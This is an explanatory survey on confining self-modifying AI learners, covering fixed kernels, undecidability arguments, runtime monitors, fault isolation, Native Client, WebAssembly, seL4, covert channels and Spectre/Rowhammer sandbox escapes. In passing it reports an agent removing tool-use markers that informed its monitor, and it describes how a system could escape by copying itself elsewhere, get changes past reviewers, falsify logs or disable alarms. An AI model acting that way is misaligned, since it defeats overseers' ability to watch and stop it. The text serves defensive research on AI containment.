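Zhang and colleagues suggest using a fixed part for safety as well as grading, so that it could evaluate and halt the rest of the system. Ouroboros has a similar part, a supervisor that reads the owner's stop command before the agent can process it. The owner's spending limit is also outside the agent. Halting a program is much easier than judging it, since the supervisor only has to recognise one command and end some processes. Reviewing Ouroboros's code changes is harder, and Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may share blind spots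 with the agent because they are all language models.

### What a fixed kernel gives up

A fixed kernel, like a fixed interpreter, need not restrict what a system can compute. The system could even simulate a different kernel and see how that kernel would have graded its work, but the fixed kernel would still determine its actual grade.

The system loses the chance to improve the kernel. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their fixed method of choosing parents limits the Darwin Gödel Machine, but they warn that letting the system change that method could take exponentially more computing. Some later work has made this part editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as examples of systems that can modify their own procedure for making modifications.

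The Infinity Machine shows how this loss can occur in practice. Its kernel gives each agent a named strategy from a list. The original list included cautious strategies, and agents given one of these and a record-holding solution to start from often returned the solution unchanged. Ganesan replaced the list by hand for mathematics and machine learning, and the next sessions produced a new mathematical result and a better language model. A kernel bug also kept the notes from the first 16 runs out of the system's memory until he fixed it. The commenter who first proposed a fixed program had predicted that it could report its bugs but not fix them. Ganesan's agents reported several faults in the files he had given them and worked around them where they could.

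Some of this loss is avoidable. An agent can't change its own grade by editing a list of strategies, so by Ganesan's own rule the list could be part of the genome, and he plans to let the system propose new strategies. Graders are harder to include. As a system improves, it reaches the top score on its existing tests and needs more difficult ones, but if it writes those itself, it may make them easy to pass. Ganesan instead has one agent write a test, a second try to exploit it, and a third check the winning answer without seeing the test. In three runs, this caught one outdated record that would have led to a false discovery, but it missed the reversed score.

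People can also update a kernel that the system itself can't change. Ouroboros gives its owner three settings. One blocks all changes to the agent's code, another allows changes except to protected files, and the most permissive allows changes to protected files too if the reviewers agree. The more the owner permits, the more safety depends on whether the agent can get a bad change past its reviewers, by accident or by persuasion. An owner who blocks all changes has to find and fix every fault personally.

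None of these arrangements helps if the new version can run somewhere else. An agent with a network connection and the password to a cloud account could start a copy of itself, without the kernel, on another computer and leave every protected file unchanged. This is the old objection that an AI can always write a new program and turn itself off. Ganesan's agents have no network access for most of their work and never receive his credentials, so the sandbox, rather than the rule about kernel files, prevents them from doing this.

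## What can be decided about a program before it runs

Ganesan's kernel can detect whether a file has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. The third premise of the infeasibility argument is that nobody could judge harm reliably, because the safety of each procedure depends on how it behaves together with every other procedure the learner will ever write. Computability theory seems to support this premise, since it includes a proof that no program can sort all other programs into harmful and harmless ones without a mistake, but it's less clear that confinement needs such a program.

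### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem asks for a program that can always tell which in advance. If every program has a number, this program would compute the function that *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* writes as

h(m, n) = 1 if program m eventually halts on input n, and 2 if it never does

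Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose there were such a program, H, which takes a program's number and an input and returns 1 if the program halts and 2 if it doesn't. We could then write a program C that takes a number m and uses H to find out whether program m halts when its input is m. If H returns 1, C loops forever, and if H returns 2, C halts. When C runs on its own number, c, it loops if H returns 1 for (c, c) and halts if H returns 2, so H is wrong either way.

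Anyone can run a program and wait to see whether it halts, but one that is still running after a year might halt the next day or never.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs compute. Write φₓ for the function that program x computes, and let P be any property that some of these functions have and others lack. Then

no program can decide, for every x, whether φₓ has property P

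*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that no program can decide, for every possible password checker, whether the checker accepts exactly one password.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a program can answer by counting them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives this example but argues that the theorem does apply to safety, because safety is about what a system does.

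### Perfect detectors for viruses and for harm

In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen used a contrary program to show that perfect virus detection is impossible. A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Suppose a detector could recognise every virus and never raise a false alarm. Someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own text, spreads if the detector passes it, and does nothing if the detector flags it. The detector is wrong in both cases, but flagging the program is the less serious mistake because it only raises a false alarm.

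Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar argument about AI, using the halting problem directly.

1. Suppose a checker Harm(R, D) always gives the right answer to whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, runs a procedure that harms humans.
3. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly if T halts:

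Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T halts on I

4. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

They then assume that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, can simulate a universal Turing machine, takes input as complex as the state of the world, and can perform at least one harmful operation. They conclude from these assumptions that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

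This conclusion depends on an unusual definition of containment, in which the control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it run otherwise. A locked vault wouldn't count, because it would also prevent harmless actions. The third step also assumes that a computation without outside access is safe. If an operating system always blocked the harmful procedure, every version of HaltHarm would be harmless, and nobody would need to know whether T halts to establish that.

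Haider (2024), in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, adds four more obstacles. Some orders are contradictory, such as "Disobey this order". Nobody has reduced morality to a complete set of rules. An AI may have reasons to resist correction. And by Löb's theorem, it can't prove that its own reasoning is sound. Haider concludes that complete control is impossible, but defines complete control as both fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every scenario. Confinement doesn't require full prediction. The maker of a pocket calculator can't predict which sums people will do on it, but can be sure that it won't make phone calls. Haider recommends runtime monitoring, human oversight and formal verification as imperfect safeguards, which many critics of the impossibility argument would also support.

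### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers don't need to judge arbitrary programs. It points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable.

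Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard prediction is, but the example also supports this reply. Among all halting machines with a given number of states, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols on a blank strip. No program can identify busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, the best five-state machine found had run for 47,176,870 steps before halting. About 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and confirmed the record. Larger machines may need new ideas, but people can often work out particular cases.

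However, a general learner is a particular program that runs arbitrary ones. Its procedures are inputs to a fixed interpreter, and if that interpreter is universal, no checker can decide for every procedure whether it will halt, even though the learner's designers know exactly which interpreter will run it. The designers may still be able to prove something about all the procedures at once, for instance that the interpreter never opens a file. The proof sketched earlier for Minsky's machine was of this kind.

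CSER also suggests that designers could engineer an AI "to not execute arbitrary subroutines", because the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. It compares the AI to a person with pencil and paper, who could carry out any program but has reasons for choosing certain ones. This plausibly describes what a learner would usually do, but a designer who can't foresee the learner's tasks can't list the right subroutines in advance, and a memory and a loop already make many learners universal. CSER says only that prediction is possible in principle, and warns that complex programs may have unintended consequences.

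### Checkers that sometimes refuse

The proofs rule out a checker that is always right, works on every program and always gives an answer. They don't rule out a checker that accepts only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Its only mistakes would be rejecting harmless programs.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives a simple example. No checker can decide whether an arbitrary program eventually halts, but a checker can decide whether a program halts within 100 steps on every input. In 100 steps the program can read at most 100 symbols, so the checker can try every input of that length. If the checker accepts only programs that pass this test, it will never let through one that runs forever, but it will reject many that would have halted after step 100.

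Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case we must accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But if the checker errs only when it wrongly rejects a harmless program, its errors never let a harmful one run. These rejections make the checker less useful, and in the extreme case it avoids every harmful program by rejecting everything.

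The learner could reduce the number of safe programs rejected by finding proofs of safety itself. In proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys a certain rule. Finding the proof may take ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical. A learner could attach a proof to each new procedure and discard any it can't prove safe. This is close to the proof checker that someone suggested in the original forum exchange, and to the Gödel machine, except that the proof concerns safety instead of usefulness. Some safe procedures would still be discarded for lack of a proof, just as the Gödel machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove useful.

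A designer can also restrict the language instead of checking each program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from a finite set of operations with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Every program built this way has the property, so nobody has to examine the combinations one by one, which partly answers the third premise. But this only works for properties that survive combination. "Always halts" does if programs can only run one after another, but "leaks no contacts" doesn't, as we saw with the procedures that read an address book and send messages.

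### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues argue that AI systems should always halt, because their behaviour then becomes decidable. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers already halts on every input, since it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, a checker could run it on all 2^L inputs and test every output. With 1,000 bits, this would take about 10^301 runs, so the check is possible only in principle.

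Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to test each output as it appears. A judge function checks the output against the input, and if the output fails, the system returns a standard output that passes. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might return 1.3. A function that replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0 guarantees a valid probability for every picture, without anyone having to predict what the network will do. They acknowledge that a judge for harmlessness would be far harder to write.

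An agent that calls a language model in a loop may never stop, even if each call is guaranteed to end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest adding a penalty to the system's utility function that grows the longer the system runs. The penalty is a weaker measure because it works only if the system pursues the intended utility function, whereas a counter outside the system's control stops it regardless of its goals.

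Contrary to the paper's claim, a guarantee of halting doesn't make the system's other properties decidable. Take any program T and write another that reads a number n, runs T for n steps, and outputs 1 if T has finished and 0 if it hasn't. The new program halts on every n. It outputs 1 for some n exactly when T halts, so no checker can decide for every T whether the new program ever outputs 1. To decide this kind of question in advance, the designer also needs to limit the size of the input, as the fixed network does. The judge doesn't have this problem, because it only has to examine one finished output at a time.

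Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle follow an isolated one until it halts or repeats a state. Some people therefore object that everything about real computers is decidable. But a computer with M bits of memory has 2^M states. One megabit, far less than a phone has, gives about 10^301,030 states, and Melo and colleagues point out that the checker would need a much larger computer than the one it is checking. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* adds that a network connection or a person at a keyboard effectively gives a program an endless tape, since bandwidth limits the rate of input but not its total. A time limit would cap the total, but the number of possible inputs would still be enormous.

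### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can stop a program when it attempts a forbidden act, rather than predict the act beforehand. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) worked out which rules this method can enforce. Its monitors observe a program's steps as they happen and terminate the program if its next step would break the rule. Their decisions can't depend on later steps or on other ways the run might have gone.

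Such a monitor has to judge each run separately. If it stops a run partway, the part so far must already break the rule, because the program might end there and nothing later would put it right. Every violation must also show after a finite number of steps. Writing σ for a run and σ[..i] for its first i steps, this last condition is

if σ breaks the rule, then for some i, σ[..i] already breaks it

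Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. "Never delete the log" is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite step. A rule such as "eventually answer every customer" doesn't qualify, because the answer might still come no matter how long a customer has waited.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A narrower version, applying only to a secret file, needs a two-state automaton.

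| Current state | Program reads the secret file | Program sends a network message | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not read (start) | Move to "read" | Allow | Allow |
| Read | Allow | Stop the program | Allow |

Suppose an assistant downloads a web page, reads the secret file, adds up some numbers and tries to send an email. The automaton is in its first state during the download, so it allows the network messages. Reading the file moves it to the second state, and the arithmetic leaves it there. The second state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops the assistant before the email leaves.

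The monitor needs only one bit of memory. It doesn't have to analyze the assistant's procedures, even if the assistant runs a universal language or wrote the email procedure a minute earlier. Because the monitor watches the whole system, it also works when one procedure reads the file and another tries to send the message. Nobody has to test the procedures in combination, so the third premise is much weaker for rules of this kind.

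Monitors are also easy to combine, because several running together enforce all their rules at once. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) does this by building a separate small automaton for each clause of a policy and running the automata side by side in the kernel, the core of the operating system. They all read the same updated record of events, and the policy is violated if any one of them detects a violation.

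The guarantee holds only if the program can't change the automaton's state or rules and the monitor receives a true and complete account of the program's steps. The second condition failed in the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment, when an agent removed the markers that recorded its use of tools. Someone also has to identify every way to send a message, including ones Schneider describes as "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Finally, the monitor must be able to stop whatever breaks the rule. It can't enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing even after it stops the program.

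### Why no single run can show a leak

The automaton enforces "send nothing after reading the secret", which is stricter than "reveal nothing about the secret". It would block an email about the weather if the assistant had already read the file. A less restrictive monitor would have to recognise which messages reveal something about the secret, and a single run doesn't contain enough information to determine that.

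Suppose the secret is a digit from 0 to 9. One program always prints 7, and another prints the secret. When the secret happens to be 7, both print 7 and a monitor may see exactly the same steps. Only the second program leaks, and the difference appears only when someone compares this run with what would have happened if the secret had been 8. The rule is therefore about pairs of runs:

if two runs differ only in the secret, an outsider must see the same output in both

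This version suits programs that make no random choices. Schneider notes that a monitor can create an information leak by stopping runs, even when none of those runs leaked anything. Suppose a third program ignores the secret digit and prints a random one. All 100 combinations of secret and output are possible, so the output reveals nothing. If a monitor stops every run in which the two digits differ, only ten combinations remain, and anyone who sees the output knows the secret. By contrast, removing runs never breaks a safety property.

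A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property. The two-state automaton does this if it covers every route by which data can leave. This is often sensible, but a learner that needs both private files and the internet becomes much less useful.

### What rewriting a program adds

A designer can also change the program before it runs. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that a file's existence must stay secret. A program obeys this rule if it behaves exactly as it would if the file weren't there. No monitor can enforce this in general. Even if it ran a second copy without the file and compared the two, they might behave the same but take different numbers of steps, so the monitor might wait forever for one to catch up.

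A rewriter can enforce the rule easily by changing the program so that every list of files it requests leaves out the secret one. If the program would have ignored the file, its behaviour stays the same, and if it would have reacted to the file, it no longer can. The rewriter never finds out which kind of program it had. For a rule P, a rewriter R must satisfy two conditions for every program M:

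R(M) obeys P

if M already obeys P, then R(M) behaves like M

Hamlen and colleagues compare this method with monitors and advance checks. The table shows which can enforce each of four rules exactly, meaning they stop every violation without interfering with programs that obey the rule.

| Rule | Check before running | Monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
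| Never write to the part of the disk that starts the computer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behave as if the secret file didn't exist | No | No | Yes |
| Halt on at least one input | No | No | No |

The last row assumes that two programs count as behaving alike if they halt on the same inputs.

They also corrected Schneider's account of monitors, which had treated as enforceable some rules that no monitor can enforce in time. Suppose a program announces that it has finished with a resource, and the system then gives the resource to another program and can't take it back. The rule is that the first program must not make this announcement if it might use the resource again. Predicting whether it will is as hard as the halting problem, and a monitor that waits for the second use detects the violation too late. A monitor therefore has to act while it can still prevent the harm. For example, if an AI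 system can send messages that nobody can recall, the monitor has to check them before they are sent.

### When the checked text changes

A check made before a program runs covers only the text that was checked. If a checker proves that an agent's harness contains no command to contact the network, the proof doesn't cover a harness the agent writes later. For a learner that acts on its own notes, the text to be checked includes those notes, so each new note may invalidate an earlier check of its behaviour. Rewriting has the same limitation, because the learner's new code won't contain the changes that the rewriter made to the old code.

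One solution is to repeat the check at every change, as Ouroboros does by reviewing each edit to its code. This works only if no new version can run without passing the check. If the procedures are entries that an interpreter runs, the interpreter itself has to reject unchecked ones.

Small error rates also add up. Hope, the long-running copy of Ouroboros, made 1,085 changes to itself. If each change independently had a 0.1% chance of being harmful and still passing review, the chance of at least one harmful change would be

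1 − 0.999^1085 ≈ 66%

A checker that errs only by refusing doesn't accumulate this risk, but it may reject more and more of the learner's improvements.

The alternative is to check something the learner can't change. A proof about a fixed interpreter stays valid no matter how many procedures the learner writes for it. A monitor at the system's boundary also keeps working when the learner's code changes, because it checks the system's actions rather than its code.

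Its rules can still become outdated when the surroundings change. Suppose the two-state automaton correctly covers every way the assistant can send a message, and then someone gives the assistant a shared folder that another program uploads every night. Saving a file there is now a way to send it, but the automaton still classes the save as "anything else" and allows it.

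## Enforcing limits without understanding the code

The last premise of the infeasibility argument is that no sandbox has resisted skilled attackers without constant patching. Sandboxes do have a poor record. In slides on the security of web programs, Stievenart counts 1,078 published flaws in Flash, a browser plug-in that many websites once used for video and games. Of these, 842 led to arbitrary code execution.

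But much of this record concerns systems with a large trusted base, the hardware and software that must be correct for a sandbox's guarantee to hold. Ansel, Marchenko and colleagues point out in *Language-Independent Sandboxing of Just-In-Time Compilation and Self-Modifying Code* (2011) that Java and JavaScript rely on large amounts of possibly flawed machine code to run quickly. The version they used of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, had about 190,000 lines, and Mono, which runs C# programs, had about 386,000. The premise may therefore be evidence about large programs more than about sandboxes. Some mechanisms need much less trusted code because they limit only where a program can write, where it can jump and what it can call, regardless of what the program is for.

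### Masking an address

*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) describes a way for a program to load extensions written by strangers, such as new data types for a database, without letting a faulty extension damage the rest of the program. Running each extension as a separate process would be safe but slow. On one test machine, a round trip between processes took about 205 microseconds, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary call within a program. The method, called software fault isolation, instead keeps the extension inside the host program and changes the extension's instructions. A call to the extension then takes 1.1 microseconds.

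Suppose an extension may write only to addresses from 0x20000000 to 0x20FFFFFF. (The 0x marks a number in base 16, where each digit stands for four bits.) Before each instruction that writes to a calculated address, the compiler inserts two more, which together compute

safe address = (address AND 0x00FFFFFF) OR 0x20000000

The AND sets the first two digits to zero and keeps the other six. The OR then sets the first two to 20. If the extension tries to write to 0x7F123456, which belongs to another part of the program, the AND gives 0x00123456 and the OR gives 0x20123456. The write lands inside the extension's region, whatever the extension's author intended. An address already in the region stays the same, so a correct extension works as before.

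This method doesn't detect the mistake. The extension has probably damaged its own data and may later crash or give wrong answers, but the rest of the program is intact. A slower variant instead checks the address and stops the extension if the address is wrong, which helps programmers find the bug.

An attacker might try to jump past the two inserted instructions straight to the write. Wahbe and colleagues prevent this by reserving one of the processor's registers for safe addresses. Only the inserted instructions can change this register, and every guarded write uses it. A program that skips the masking therefore writes to whichever safe address the register already held. Jumps to calculated addresses are guarded the same way. Code has a separate region, so the extension can't overwrite its own instructions.

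Nobody has to trust the compiler either, because a verifier checks the finished machine code when the host loads an extension. The verifier finds every instruction that changes a reserved register and rejects the extension unless the register is safe again before anything uses it. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the verifier only checks whether the text of the code follows a pattern. It may reject harmless code from a different compiler.

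The masking slowed programs by about 4% on average. This version leaves reads unguarded, so an extension can't change the host's passwords but can read them. Guarding reads as well raised the average slowdown to 22% on one machine and 18% on the other. Masking also doesn't stop an extension from deleting the host's files by calling the operating system directly, so Wahbe and colleagues redirect such calls to trusted code that decides which ones to allow.

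McCamant and Morrisett (2006) note in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* that the original method works only on processors with a simple, regular instruction set. Most PC processors have instructions of different lengths, so a jump into the middle of a long instruction can make the processor read the remaining bytes as a different instruction, one that the verifier never examined.

Native Client, a sandbox that Google built to run machine code in Chrome, solves this by dividing the code into bundles of 32 bytes. No instruction may span two bundles, and a calculated jump can go only to the start of a bundle. Each guard shares a bundle with the instruction it protects, and no jump may land between them. The verifier can therefore find every instruction that could run.

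### Letting a program write more of itself

Software fault isolation originally required all the code in advance, because the verifier checked it only when the host loaded it. That ruled out just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs. The JavaScript engine V8 also keeps rewriting its machine code, for instance to cache where an object's properties are in memory. A ban on self-modification would have ruled out this kind of caching, and V8 ran about 12 times slower when Ansel and colleagues turned the caching off.

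They extended Native Client so that a program can write new machine code but can't install it. The program first writes the code into ordinary data memory, which the processor will not execute, and then asks Native Client's trusted runtime to install it. The runtime does the following:

1. It checks that the requested destination is in the region reserved for code and begins at the start of a bundle.
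2. It copies the new code into its own private memory, so that the program can't swap in something else after the check.
3. It runs the same validator that checked the original program, and stops here if the code fails.
4. It checks that the destination is unused and reserves it, in a single step that no other part of the program can interrupt.
5. It copies the code to its destination. Until the copy is complete, each bundle begins with a halt instruction, which shuts down the whole program if anything tries to run it.

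A program can also request changes to installed code. The replacement must pass the validator, have the same size and instruction boundaries as the old code, and not add, remove or alter a guard. This permits small edits, such as changing a number inside an instruction. To delete code, the runtime puts a halt instruction at the start of each bundle and waits until every thread (a part of the program that can run alongside others) has called the runtime, which shows that none is still running the deleted code.

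The order of these operations matters because changing code while a processor is running it can cause errors. When Ansel and colleagues made such changes in the obvious way, every processor they tested could execute a garbled mixture of the old and new instructions.

The guarantee follows from an argument like the one sketched earlier for Minsky's machine. At the start, the code region contains only validated instructions and halt instructions. Adding, changing or deleting code preserves this property, so it holds after any number of modifications.

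| Language system | Processor | Share of its code changed to suit the sandbox | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 (JavaScript) | 32-bit | 1.0% | 28% and 32% on two sets of tests |
| V8 (JavaScript) | 64-bit | 2.6% | 51% and 60% on the same two sets |
| Mono (C#) | 32-bit | 0.6% | 2% |
| Mono (C#) | 64-bit | 0.8% | 21% |

The worst result was a 196% slowdown on V8's cryptography tests, mainly because of a shortcut in how the 64-bit port stored large whole numbers. Most of the other overhead came from the guards and the empty instructions that fill the bundles.

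This design also removes V8 and Mono from the trusted base, so flaws in their hundreds of thousands of lines of code no longer endanger the computer. Normally, a web page that takes over V8 can run any machine code with V8's permissions. Inside Native Client, the page can only submit machine code to the validator, as any program in the sandbox can.

Ansel and colleagues measured the sandbox's speed but didn't have anyone attack it. Researchers whom Google invited to attack an early version of Native Client in 2009 found flaws, so even a small trusted base needs patching. Still, the sandbox accepts self-written code in its most dangerous form, raw processor instructions, with a slowdown that would be acceptable for many purposes. This counts against the claim that self-written code makes confinement hopeless, which the premise about sandboxes was supposed to show.

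### WebAssembly and its inner weaknesses

Google announced in 2017 that it would drop Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, a compact program format that browsers translate into machine code. The addresses in a WebAssembly program are positions in an array of bytes, not locations in the computer's real memory, and the translated program can't read or write outside the array. The program's instructions are stored elsewhere. As the developer sunfishcode explains in an online discussion, an attacker can load machine code into the array but can't make the program jump to it, because every jump must go to a known destination.

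According to lecture notes from MIT CSAIL, the translator must produce machine code that accesses only the module's own variables and memory, and jumps only to other translated code, never to a point that skips a check. A bug in the translator could break these guarantees, so the developers of Wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly outside the browser, are adding hardware checks on jumps as a second line of defence. Wasmtime also lets a program open only the files and folders that someone has explicitly given it.

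These measures protect the host from the program better than they protect the program from its own input. According to the WebAssembly project's documentation, attackers can't inject code or chain together arbitrary fragments of a module's code, but they may still be able to misdirect calls between its functions. Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel (2020), in *Everything Old is New Again*, found "a perhaps surprising lack of binary security". For instance, an attacker who exploits a flaw in a module may be able to overwrite values that its programmer declared constant.

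Suppose a WebAssembly program summarises documents and has permission to send the summaries by email. A malicious document that exploits a flaw in the program could make it email something else. The document's author would then control the program, even though nothing had escaped the sandbox. This matters most for a learner when the sandboxed program is its harness, because the harness reads text from strangers and usually holds the permissions.

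A WebAssembly module can't add instructions to itself. It can generate a new module and pass it to the host to load, if the host supports this, and the translator then applies the same checks to the new module. This is similar to Native Client's approach, except that the translator does the checking instead of a validator.

### Proofs about one program and proofs about all of them

Another approach is to prove what a self-modifying program will do. Most methods for proving programs correct assume that the code stays fixed. In *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007), Hongxu Cai and colleagues dropped this assumption by treating instructions as ordinary data in memory, so a proof can describe a change to the code just as it would a change to a number. They applied the method to a series of small programs that rewrite themselves, and a computer checked the proofs.

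People had to write those proofs. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* describes a program that automates part of that work. It analyses machine code that may change as it runs and extracts facts about which memory the code can safely use. The analyser comes with a proof of correctness and has handled several of the examples by Cai and colleagues.

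A proof of this kind can establish much more than Native Client's validator can, including that a program gives the right answers. But it covers only one program, and whoever writes the proof needs to know how that program will rewrite itself, which the designer of a general learner doesn't know. Native Client guarantees only that code stays within its region, but this holds for every program that passes the validator, including programs nobody has thought of yet.

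The two approaches can also work together. Researchers have proved a small just-in-time compiler correct for every program in its simple input language. A single proof covers an unlimited number of generated programs because the compiler translates them all by the same fixed method. A learner could use such a compiler to run its procedures faster. The proof would guarantee that the machine code carries out the procedure correctly, but not that the procedure is a good idea.

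### Leaks through channels nobody meant to provide

Keeping a program inside its memory region doesn't stop it from passing on a secret. Lampson's 1973 paper on confinement described several ways the stranger's tax calculator could leak the user's income. It could write the income to a file or send it to another program. It could also hide the income in something it is allowed to produce, such as the bill for its services, perhaps by varying the last few digits of the price.

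The calculator could even send data through something that nobody regards as a means of communication, which Lampson called a covert channel. For example, it might alternate between heavy computation and very little. Another program on the same computer could measure when its own work slows down and read the pattern as ones and zeros. Other programs would disturb the signal, but the calculator could repeat the message until it got through. At one bit per second, sending a 128-bit encryption key would take just over two minutes.

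Lampson suggested rules for preventing leaks. A confined program must not store anything that remains after it finishes, and any program it calls must be either trusted or confined as well. The user must be able to see everything that goes out through permitted channels such as the bill. For covert channels, the operating system must make the program's visible behaviour match a pattern fixed in advance. It could always give the calculator exactly one second of processor time in every ten. This wastes processor time when the calculator is idle and slows it down when it is busy.

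These rules don't require anyone to understand the calculator, but the operating system has to enforce them without exception, and most operating systems are too complicated for anyone to prove that they do.

### EROS and seL4

EROS, a research operating system, could confine a program without reading its code. It controlled access through capabilities, which are tokens that each identify an object, such as a file, and permit certain actions on it. Programs could pass capabilities to each other but couldn't forge them. To start a program in confinement, EROS checked only the capabilities the program would start with. Each had to either provide no way to send information out or have the user's specific approval.

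In 2000 Jonathan Shapiro and Samuel Weber proved that if a program passes this check, neither it nor anything it later creates can change an object outside the approved set. They went through each operation the system offers and showed that none lets a confined group of programs gain a way to change objects outside that set. The result therefore covers a learner that keeps writing and starting new programs.

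This result is stronger than computability theory might suggest. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no program can decide, for every possible system of permissions, whether a given permission could eventually reach someone who shouldn't have it. Like Rice's theorem, their proof is about arbitrary systems. It doesn't apply to EROS, because EROS's rules for passing on permissions are fixed and fairly simple.

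Shapiro and Weber's proof is about a mathematical model of EROS, so it applies to the actual code only if the code matches the model. It also leaves out covert channels.

The developers of seL4, another small operating system kernel, closed much of the gap between model and code. In 2009 they completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 9,000 lines of C match its specification. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues proved that the kernel can keep groups of programs from learning about each other except through permitted connections. Their proof applies the previous section's rule about pairs of runs to groups of programs.

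If the kernel let a waiting program start as soon as another had finished, the starting time would reveal something about the first program's work, so Murray and colleagues gave each group a fixed place in a timetable. They also had to assume that devices neither interrupt the processor nor write directly to memory, because either would create further connections between groups. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described, that the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written low-level code are correct, and that whoever set up the system specified the permitted connections correctly.

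Within these assumptions, the result holds for every program the kernel might run, however clever it is and however often it has rewritten its own code. This contradicts the premise about sandboxes if we read that premise as a general law, but it agrees with the original argument's concession that a provable method might succeed. However, seL4 provides much less than an ordinary operating system. Most services an AI system needs, such as file storage and drivers for graphics processors, would have to run on top of it, and the kernel's proof doesn't cover them.

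### Why timing and hardware faults escape the proofs

A proof can only cover what its mathematical model contains. A processor model typically has registers, memory, and rules for how each instruction changes them. It usually has no clock, so two runs that end in the same state count as identical even if one takes twice as long. Murray and colleagues' proof covers leaks through anything the kernel stores, but not through timing.

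Time is hard to include in the model because how long an instruction takes depends on what the processor did before. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster to read than main memory. A program can therefore find out what data another program has been using by timing its own reads. Manufacturers often don't document these mechanisms in enough detail for a proof.

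In 2018 researchers disclosed an attack of this type called Spectre. To save time, a processor guesses the result of a check and starts on the next instructions before the check finishes. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. A program can use these traces to get information about memory that a bounds check should have kept it from reading, even though the read never happened under the rules of its language. Browser developers responded partly by moving websites into separate processes, which gave up some of the speed that Wahbe and colleagues had gained by keeping everything in one process.

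Hardware faults can also break a guarantee. In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien escaped from Native Client using Rowhammer, a fault in which repeated memory access flips neighbouring bits. The validator had correctly approved their program, but the flipped bits turned approved instructions into forbidden ones. Google responded by banning an instruction that made the attack easier.

Designers can reduce a timing leak without understanding its cause. If an observer can distinguish N moments at which a reply might arrive, each reply can carry up to log₂ N bits in its timing. With 1,000 moments, that is about 10 bits. A container that releases replies only at one, two, three or four minutes after a request reduces this to 2 bits, but users then have to wait at least a minute for every reply. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on who might be observing the timing, because a covert channel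 is useless unless someone can read it.

### A container for testing an unknown system

Babcock and colleagues designed their container for researchers who want to test an AI system without knowing how capable it is. Even a test to find out whether the system is safe to test may be unsafe. The container has six requirements, and an ordinary sandbox fails to meet most of them.

| Requirement | Example of what could go wrong without it |
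|---|---|
| No unintended channels in or out | The system reads deleted files that are still on the disk, or signals through radio interference |
| Trustworthy logs and debugging data | Developers see a record that the system has composed for them |
| Reliable checks | The system disables the alarms that should shut it down |
| Reproducible runs | The system does something suspicious, and nobody can repeat the run to find out why |
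| Secure reset | The system leaves code in a device's built-in software, and it is still there for the next test |
| Isolation between tests | Two experiments on the same computer exchange information |

Disconnecting the computer from every network, a common proposal, reduces the number of channels, but the system could still falsify its logs or tamper with the hardware. Developers may also create new connections, because working on an isolated computer is inconvenient.

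No software available in 2016 met all six requirements. Babcock and colleagues noted recent flaws in the Linux mechanism that restricts what a program may ask of the operating system, and in popular software for running virtual machines. They and the infeasibility argument's author both expected such flaws to keep appearing. Babcock and colleagues therefore proposed nesting several mechanisms. A learner that took over its own process would have to break out of an operating system sandbox, and then a virtual machine, before it could attack the limits of the computer running it. The outer layers would include detectors for any breach, so that developers could shut the system down before it got further.

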